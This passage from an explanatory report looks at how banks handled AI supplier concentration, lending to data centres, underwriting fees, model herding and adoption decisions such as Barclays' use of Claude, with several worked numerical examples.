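or 13 minutes a year. But if one failure in ten affects both labs, perhaps because they rent computers from the same cloud company, the figure is more than four hours. Governments can cause shared failures too. In the same summer, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so a bank hoping to replace an Anthropic model with OpenAI's newest might have had to wait.

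The European Central Bank (ECB) published research on shared suppliers on November 18. As EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports, the researchers found that banks and asset managers using the same technology could face shared risks even when they used it for different tasks. One bank might use a model to detect fraud and another might use one to score credit, but both models would stop if the cloud company running them failed. A bank can also be exposed through its borrowers, the researchers noted, because they may depend on the same suppliers. The researchers wanted stronger oversight of critical providers and better data on who uses what.

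Kerbl is less worried about this. He points out that many companies develop AI models and that their number is growing, and he cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that the share of models that are open-source rose from about 30% in 2021 to 80% in 2024. If a few suppliers did dominate, he thinks they would mainly charge more, which would hurt customers without threatening the financial system. But the number of available models is a poor measure of dependence, because most banks could still buy from the same three labs. And an outage or a government order, unlike a price rise, can stop work at every customer on the same day.

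Nobody can remotely switch off a copy of an open model on a bank's own computers, so PNC's plan to build more of its own AI infrastructure could make it less vulnerable to an event like the one in June. In exchange, the bank would have to run the computers itself and accept a somewhat weaker model. A model that is six months behind is usually good enough for drafting letters, but security teams may not be able to accept the delay. The Bank of England has noted that relying on a handful of labs for defence would concentrate risk in a new way.

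### Lending to the AI boom

Banks also lend money that borrowers expect to repay from AI companies' growth. The five largest builders of AI data centres, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), they were on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from financially strong companies. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reported the Bank of England's October 1 estimate that about $450 billion of AI debt had been issued so far that year. That figure probably includes other kinds of borrower besides hyperscalers.

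Some of the borrowing does not appear in the technology companies' accounts. A technology company that wants a data centre may ask a separate company to borrow the money, build the centre and rent it to the technology company. The technology company's promise to pay rent, and sometimes a guarantee, backs the loan. The Bank of England estimated that the hyperscalers owed or had committed more than $4 trillion, including such promises.

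The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a lab that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. Both companies report growth, so a lender may overestimate how much outside customers are buying.

A hypothetical loan shows how a slowdown could hurt a bank. A developer borrows $8 billion at 7% to build a data centre and repays it in equal amounts over 15 years. A lab rents the building for the first five years, then leaves because it is developing new models more slowly and needs less computing for that work. The next tenant pays 40% less.

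| Each year | First tenant | Next tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Rent after running costs | $1,100 million | $660 million |
| Loan payments | $878 million | $878 million |
| Left for the developer | $222 million | −$218 million |

The developer still owes $6.2 billion and can no longer pay. The lenders take the building and sell it. A buyer who expects ten more years of the lower rent and wants a 10% return would offer about $4.1 billion. The lenders lose $2.1 billion, about a third of the debt, and a bank that held a tenth of the loan loses $210 million. A large bank could easily bear that loss once, but a slowdown would affect many data centres at the same time.

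The risk is greater because the loans often last longer than the equipment. In July the Bank of England noted that much AI debt runs for more than ten years, while chips have short and uncertain lives and a building may become outdated if it can't support the newest chips. A slowdown might even help lenders, because labs that replaced their models less often might keep using older chips and buildings for longer.

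How much a slowdown hurts depends a lot on its form. Under Amodei's proposal, customers would still use existing models, which takes a lot of computing, so finished data centres with good tenants would probably keep earning. Half-built data centres, and those whose owners were counting on future demand, would be hurt most.

Share prices would react sooner than rents. A simple formula for the value of a company whose profits grow at a steady rate for ever is

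value = next year's profit ÷ (*r* − *g*),

where *r* is the return that investors want and *g* is the growth rate. If they want 9% and expect growth of 6%, the company is worth 33 times next year's profit. If they come to expect 4%, it is worth 20 times. The company is still growing, but its shares have lost 40% of their value. This is why a slowdown at the labs could cause large losses even if nobody stopped using AI.

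The Bank of England had modelled a fall of about that size. In its July scenario, investors lose faith in AI's profits, US shares drop 45% over six quarters, companies' borrowing costs jump, and UK output ends up 2.2% lower. Its staff concluded that British banks could withstand this because they had already passed stress tests at least as severe. For American banks, the nearest comparison is the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test, in which share prices fell by about half and unemployment rose to 10%. All 22 banks tested, including Bank of America and PNC, stayed above their minimum capital requirements.

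In November, companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week, according to Morningstar, and then partly recovered. The Bank of England found that the effects on other markets were limited. It was more worried about a larger shock, in which investors who had borrowed to buy shares would also have to sell government bonds to raise cash.

Losses may also reach a bank indirectly. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, warned in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that even banks with little direct exposure to AI could suffer through their links with non-banks. One such link is private credit, where investment funds lend directly to companies. The OECD estimated that AI's share of private credit rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. These funds often borrow from banks. A fund's investors take the first losses, which protects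 the bank, but the bank may not know how many of its borrowers depend on the same few technology companies.

Banks could also lose money in the opposite case, where AI improves very fast. Kerbl expects that this would cause layoffs and business failures, so more people and companies would be unable to repay their loans. If a bank lends to both data centres and software companies, bad news for one group might be good news for the other. That would give the bank some protection, though the gains and losses are unlikely to cancel exactly.

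Public alarm could start a fall. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reported that on November 9 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, listed weaker public trust among the dangers, along with late or disappointing profits. A bank chief who calls for calm after a week of warnings may therefore be protecting the bank's loans as well as reassuring its customers.

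### Fees from Anthropic's share offering

Some banks had a more direct interest in the labs' growth. When a company first sells shares to the public, banks called underwriters find buyers, help set the price and usually buy the shares themselves before reselling them. In June, Anthropic chose Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its offering, with JPMorgan also involved, according to PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO* (2026). Chittum (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*, that each lead bank earned $113 million.

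EconoTimes' *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs Generate About $1.05 Billion in Fees* (2026) reports that Anthropic's underwriters earned about $550 million in total, and that SpaceX's earned about $500 million on its main offering earlier in the year. The two leaders therefore took about 41% of the Anthropic fees. Banks also earn fees on bonds, and if they charge an average of 0.5%, the hyperscalers' $305 billion in bonds would bring in about $1.5 billion more.

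These sums are large for single deals but small for the banks. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each take in more than $50 billion a year, so $113 million is less than a quarter of 1% of either bank's revenue. The hope of future deals probably matters more. As of July, the Bank of England expected OpenAI to offer shares too, and a bank that wants to lead that sale has a reason not to annoy the company or frighten investors.

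Fees also give a bank different incentives than loans do. A bank that lends to a data centre needs the tenant to keep paying for years. An underwriter keeps its fee even if the shares collapse a year later, so it benefits from more deals whether or not the growth lasts.

Such fees have distorted banks' advice before. In 2003 ten investment firms, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, agreed to pay about $1.4 billion after US regulators accused them of letting the pursuit of banking business influence their share research during the internet boom. Rules now reduce the problem by separating analysts from the bankers who bring in deals.

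These fees are not the main reason for banks' enthusiasm for AI. Citizens earns far less from big share offerings than Goldman Sachs does, but it was just as keen to use AI. The underwriters also did not have to dismiss the warnings to earn their fees. Amodei called for slower development before Anthropic sold its shares, and investors bought them anyway.

### Many banks making the same mistake

Banks normally make different mistakes at different times. Suppose each of 20 banks has a 5% chance in any year of badly misjudging some type of borrower. If they judge independently, five or more will make that mistake in the same year about once in 390 years. If they all rely on the same flawed model, all 20 will make it together about once in 20 years. Each bank is as reliable as before, but the financial system is much less safe, because when the model fails, no healthy bank is left to lend to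 the customers that the others turn away.

A bank's own testers could easily miss the risk of many banks using the same model. They check whether the model is accurate enough for their bank, and it may well be, but they can't see how many competitors use it. An update by the lab might change the model's answers at all of those banks on the same day.

Financial-stability researchers call this herding. Kerbl compared reports from five institutions, including the International Monetary Fund and the ECB, and found that all five cited herding, cyber risk and the difficulty of understanding how models reach their answers. He doubts that AI will make herding much worse. Investors have used trading programs and shared risk software for decades. They also hold different assets and accept different amounts of risk, so a good model should give them different advice. When one investor buys a share, its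 price rises, which makes it less attractive to the next.

The last of these arguments applies to investors looking for a bargain, but not to those who sell because prices have fallen. Many large investors did that in October 1987 under a strategy called portfolio insurance, which was meant to limit their losses by selling more as the market dropped. On October 19 the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23%, still its largest one-day percentage fall.

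The arithmetic of such a fall is simple. If each drop of 1% triggers sales that push prices down by a further *f*%, an initial drop grows to

total drop = initial drop ÷ (1 − *f*).

With *f* at 0.5, a 3% drop becomes 6%, and with *f* at 0.8, it becomes 15%. Similar models could raise *f* by making more investors sell at the same point. US exchanges now pause trading when the market falls 7% in a day, which gives people time to overrule their programs.

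Banks that buy models from different labs may still make similar decisions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Test questions are very different from loan applications, but the result is evidence against Kerbl's hope that better models will give more varied advice.

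Banks rarely let these models make large decisions, which is the best reason not to worry much for now. In July the Bank of England found that trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, help with coding and other low-risk work. Most bank lending still depends on each bank's own data and credit models, and the language model only drafts the memo. The danger would grow if reviewers stopped questioning the drafts, because the model would then be making the decision in practice.

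Kerbl also looked for signs that investors expected AI to help or harm banks. Using Nvidia's share price as a rough measure of AI progress, he compared it with the shares of 75 US banks from 2018 to 2024, allowing for movements in the wider market. A 1% rise in Nvidia's shares was associated with a 0.002% fall in the banks' shares, too small to distinguish from zero. US bank shares also didn't react consistently to the releases of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1. Investors seem to have had no clear view of what AI would do to American banks' profits. The analysis doesn't test herding, though, and the data end before banks began to use agents widely.

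Better evidence may come from Project Logos, an experiment the Bank of England is running with the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The researchers are having AI agents manage investments in a simulated market to see whether the agents all sell together, before anyone trusts similar ones with real money.

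## What banks did after September 2026

On September 29, American Banker described banks as "full steam ahead" on AI. Two days later, Anthropic announced that Barclays, one of Britain's largest banks, was extending its use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Barclays expected half of its developers to be using Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, by the end of 2026, and most of them by the end of 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays Accelerates AI Rollout With Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026).

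The announcement came 23 days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Barclays had almost certainly agreed the terms before then, so the deal itself is weak evidence of how the bank took the warnings. The publicity is better evidence. If Barclays had been embarrassed by its supplier, it could easily have asked to delay the press release by a few months, but it let two of its most senior executives be quoted in support of the deal.

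### What Barclays uses Claude for

*Barclays expands Anthropic's Claude across bank operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes two uses that were already running. One is an assistant that finds information for employees while they serve retail customers in the UK. It has been live since 2025, more than 16,000 employees use it, and it has handled more than a million searches. If the total was close to a million, that is an average of about 60 searches per employee, or at most seven a month, so most of them don't seem to use it often.

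The other use is in the bank's Global Markets business, where Claude processes about 120,000 client emails a day. It classifies each email, adds information and sends it to the right operations staff. If a person needed 20 seconds per email, this would take 667 hours a day, the work of about 83 full-time employees. Mistakes are usually easy to correct. If Claude sent 1% of the emails to the wrong team, 1,200 a day, the people who received them could forward them. The main danger is delay, which could be expensive when an email concerns a trade that has to settle that afternoon.

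Claude Code is a bigger step, because an agent that changes a bank's software can introduce a fault that nobody notices for months. Citizens had already given a coding agent to about half of its developers, so Barclays was not especially early.

Craig Bright, one of Barclays' two chief operating officers, said that increasingly capable AI was reshaping both software engineering and cybersecurity. Pachocki had made much the same observation in September while arguing for a slowdown, but Bright concluded that Barclays should build agents into the way it writes, tests and protects its systems. The two positions are compatible, since Pachocki was talking about what labs should develop and Bright about how a bank should use it. The other chief operating officer, Anne Marie Darling, promised a "secure and well-governed environment". Like the assurances from Moynihan and Wiedman, hers covers the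 bank's own use of AI but not what its supplier builds next.

### How many of Barclays' 5,000 job cuts are due to AI

On October 22 Barclays announced that it would cut about 5,000 jobs in 2026, roughly 5% of its workforce. *Barclays calls AI 'icing on the cake' as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026) reported that the bank had already cut 1,000 in the first half of the year. That leaves 4,000 for the second half. If 8% of Barclays' 93,000 employees leave in an ordinary year, about 3,700 would leave in six months, so attrition alone wouldn't be enough even if the bank replaced nobody. Bank of America's 1,000 jobs, by comparison, were 0.5% of its staff.

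Barclays did not say how many of its 5,000 job cuts were due to AI. When a reporter asked, the chief executive, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, said simpler processes and investment in technology were "driving the bulk of the efficiency gains" so far. He called AI the "icing on the cake" and said it had an important role that might grow, according to Bot Mutiny's *Barclays Cuts 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Gains* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report.

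The finance director, Anna Cross, came closer to linking particular cuts to AI, but two versions of her remark are punctuated differently, which affects how many of the cuts AI explains. In Mawson's version, about 60% of the restructuring relates to support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive", so AI explains only the loss of developers. The Guardian's version has a comma after "developers", so AI could be the reason for all the cuts in support functions. In either case, the 60% is a share of restructuring measures. If it also applied to jobs, 3,000 of the 5,000 would be in support functions, and on Mawson's version only the developers among them would be losing their jobs because of AI.

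Some journalists attributed more of the job cuts to AI than Venkatakrishnan did. Business Standard (2026) presented AI as the leading cause in its headline, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive*, and Collins (2026) described the bank as passing the work to software in *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs while handing work over to AI*. Counting AI job losses in banking from such headlines would give far too high a number.

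Sharon Graham, who leads the trade union Unite, accused Barclays of using AI as an excuse to get rid of loyal staff. Venkatakrishnan's answer partly supports her, because he said most of the gains so far came from something else. But he wasn't using AI as an excuse. Several US banks had partly credited AI for job cuts earlier in the year, and he mostly didn't, so his account is more believable than if he had credited AI more.

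Barclays expects the programme to produce more than £1.1 billion of gross savings in 2027. That would be more than £220,000 for each of the 5,000 jobs, far more than most bank employees cost. If the average is £100,000, the job cuts would save £500 million, and more than half of the total would have to come from elsewhere, such as buildings or suppliers. Cross also said that two changes had lowered costs over the previous year. Better customer technology had reduced call-centre volumes by 10%, and each branch had about 10% fewer employees. An ordinary banking app can do much of this without a frontier model.

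Barclays' third-quarter profit rose 12% to £2.3 billion, Business Standard reported, so the bank was not in trouble. Barclays said it wanted to lower its costs permanently "to generate capacity for investment", according to The News International's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (2026). As Moynihan had told investors about Bank of America, a bank may spend its savings elsewhere in the business, so the £1.1 billion won't all reach shareholders.

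### Citizens after its July target

In July, Citizens was on course to meet the targets it set in January, the first of which was benefits running at about $100 million a year by the end of 2026. Bruce Van Saun's statement on the third-quarter results in mid-October contained no new savings figure. He said the bank remained focused on "advancing our AI, technology and cybersecurity agenda" and was confident about the fourth quarter and 2027, as Lattof (2026) reported in *Citizens Bank Increases Stock Buyback After Earnings Call*.

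This is evidence that Citizens was still committed to AI, but not that the programme was on schedule. To judge that, investors would need to know how much it had saved by September. Van Saun did refer to "significant volatility in the external environment", which could cover interest rates, oil prices and the fall in technology shares, but nothing in the phrase points to the warnings about AI.

The quarter's results also show that the programme has mattered little to Citizens' profits so far. Net interest income was $1.6 billion, up 13%, or about $184 million, from a year earlier. Benefits of $100 million a year would be worth $25 million a quarter, so an investor looking at total profit would hardly notice a three-month delay to the AI projects.

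Citizens kept to its timetable even though it could have afforded a longer period of testing. The board approved another $1.3 billion of share buybacks, in which a company returns cash to investors by buying its own shares. That is about five times the $250 million the bank plans to spend on the whole programme from 2026 to 2028.

### The larger American banks

The table compares what each bank was doing before October with what it did afterwards. "Not checked" means the comparison does not cover that bank's third-quarter earnings call.

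| Bank | Before October | October to early December | Mention of the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | $450 million of yearly benefits by the end of 2028 | Still pursuing its AI plans, no new figure in the chief executive's statement | None in that statement |
| Barclays | Claude assistant for staff, restructuring under way | Claude Code for half its developers, 5,000 job cuts | None in the executives' statements on Claude |
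| Bank of America | Credited AI with productivity gains | Savings from AI built into its plans, Anthropic customer | Not checked |
| PNC | AI spending to rise 20% in 2026 | Better technology to keep deposits | Not checked |
| JPMorgan | About $2 billion a year on AI | Anthropic customer | Not checked |
| Citi | AI agents for 40,000 developers | Anthropic customer | Not checked |
| Wells Fargo | Chief executive expected AI to reduce staff | Anthropic customer | Not checked |

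The strongest evidence for American Banker's finding comes from Citizens and Barclays, and Barclays isn't an American bank. For four of the others, the evidence from after September comes partly or wholly from Anthropic. In PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026), published on November 20, Anthropic said that its customers included the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500, a ranking of American companies by revenue. Those ten almost certainly include Bank of America, JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo; Citizens is too small to be among them.

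Anthropic had just raised $107.3 billion in the biggest initial public offering in history, so it had a reason to advertise its most famous customers. Its statement about them is probably true, because a company that has just sold shares can be sued for misleading investors. But a bank with 200,000 employees counts as a customer even if only 50 people in its security team use Claude, and Bank of America would have qualified months earlier by testing its systems with Mythos. We would need to know what the ten banks spent each month to tell whether they had become more or less keen since September.

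The uses that PYMNTS lists alongside the claim vary widely in risk. Citadel, an investment firm rather than a bank, uses Claude for financial modelling, and BNY has built Claude into its operations. FIS, which sells software to banks, is working with Amalgamated Bank on an agent for money-laundering investigations. When a bank's software flags a suspicious payment, an investigator gathers the customer's records, looks for an innocent explanation and decides whether to report the case to the government. The two companies project their agent will cut the time per case by about 98%.

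At that rate, an investigation that used to take five hours would take six minutes. If a person still has to read the agent's findings and make the decision, they must do both in those six minutes. Either the cases are very simple, the 98% excludes the reviewer's time, or the reviewer will do little more than approve what the agent has written. The last would be worrying, since an investigator who approves a wrong explanation may let a criminal keep using the bank. The figure is also a forecast by companies promoting a product, so the real saving may be much smaller.

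PYMNTS's research arm found that 85% of financial services firms planned to increase their AI spending. That fits with continued enthusiasm, but it wouldn't show a moderate pullback, because a firm that cut its planned increase from 30% to 5% after the warnings would still be among the 85%.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, as Anthropic was completing its share sale, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers' main complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker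 and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with some people who want AI to develop faster. By November 24 the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026).

Anthropic still raised its $107.3 billion. Many investors had probably placed their orders before the statement came out, so the sale doesn't clearly show whether they cared about it.

The statement gave banks reason to question Anthropic as a supplier but didn't identify a safer one, since OpenAI and Google are in the same race. A bank that fully accepted the signers' argument would have more reason to buy less from every frontier lab than to switch labs. It could also ask Anthropic to restore some of the commitments it had dropped. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were in a harder position than most, because they were earning fees from selling Anthropic's shares while the signers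 were attacking the company.

The accusation is also largely irrelevant to a bank's supplier review, which covers risks to the bank itself. Anthropic could do well in such a review and still deserve the signers' criticism.

### Banks that have held back

Banks do restrict AI when they think it threatens them directly. In February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT appeared, JPMorgan limited staff use of it. Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo had restrictions too. Banks were mainly worried that employees would give confidential information to an outside company whose software nobody had approved. They acted quickly, even though the technology was fashionable and their rivals might have gained from it.

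In 2024, after the restrictions, JPMorgan opened LLM Suite, which let staff use outside models under the bank's own controls. So the bank had objected to the conditions of use, and dropped its objection once it could set them. If a lab suffered a serious breach, several banks would probably respond in a similar way, blocking its models quickly and restoring them once the lab had fixed the problem.

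Other retreats were unrelated to safety. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a voice bot was answering calls. It reversed the decision the next month, after the union complained that call volumes were rising, and admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed. The bank had cut the jobs before it was sure the bot could do the work, but it didn't turn against AI.

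In October 2026, four of the biggest US banks adopted a policy that stopped outside AI agents from moving customers' money on their own. This was the clearest case of restraint after the September warnings, but the policy applied only to other people's agents, so none of the four banks had to give up a tool that saved it money.

Barclays has introduced AI somewhat cautiously. It first used Claude to find information for employees and sort emails, and it is extending the coding agent to its developers in stages. Bacudo notes that large banks have been careful with uses that involve customers, sensitive data or internal decisions. A bank can adopt AI enthusiastically and still keep it away from the work where a mistake would do the most harm. This kind of caution predates the warnings, so it can't be a response to them.

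### Why a change of mind would be hard to see

A large bank usually settles next year's budget in the autumn and tells investors about it in January. It had therefore approved much of its spending for October to December 2026 a year earlier. Contracts with suppliers often run for several years. Citizens set its targets in January, and Barclays had made a fifth of its job cuts by the end of June. Even if what Hubinger and Amodei wrote had badly shaken the heads of both banks, their banks might have looked much the same in December.

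Knowing that a bank kept adopting AI tells us little about whether its chief had doubts. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20 of 100 bank chiefs came to have serious doubts about AI in September. Existing budgets and contracts keep 18 of those 20 banks adopting AI as planned until the end of the year. Of the other 80 banks, 79 also carry on and one cuts back for an unrelated reason. Of the 97 banks that carry on, 18, or about 19%, have a chief with serious doubts, compared with the 20% we would have estimated before looking at what the banks did.

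Only three of the 100 banks cut back, and two of those have a doubtful chief. One well-documented case of a bank pausing because of the warnings would therefore be more informative than a long list of banks that continued.

Such cases are also the least likely to become public. Anthropic has an obvious reason to announce that Barclays is buying more, but neither a lab nor a bank gains much by disclosing that a contract has shrunk. A bank that drops a supplier over safety may have to explain why it used that supplier at all. Often it would let a pilot end or buy fewer licences. The restrictions on ChatGPT in 2023 became known because they applied to thousands of employees, some of whom talked to journalists. Only ten people might know that a chief executive decided not to approve a new project.

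Private doubts are even harder to detect. A banker who thinks Hubinger's 10% estimate is about right has little reason to tell investors, who would ask why the bank still buys from Hubinger's employer. An executive who doesn't mention the warnings on an earnings call may dismiss them, may worry about them but see nothing a bank can do, or may never have been asked.

The plans that banks publish in January 2027 will be the first they could have drawn up entirely after the warnings. Even in those plans, a change in AI spending may not be a response to the warnings. Spending could fall because models have become cheaper, or rise because banks are paying more to defend themselves against hackers.
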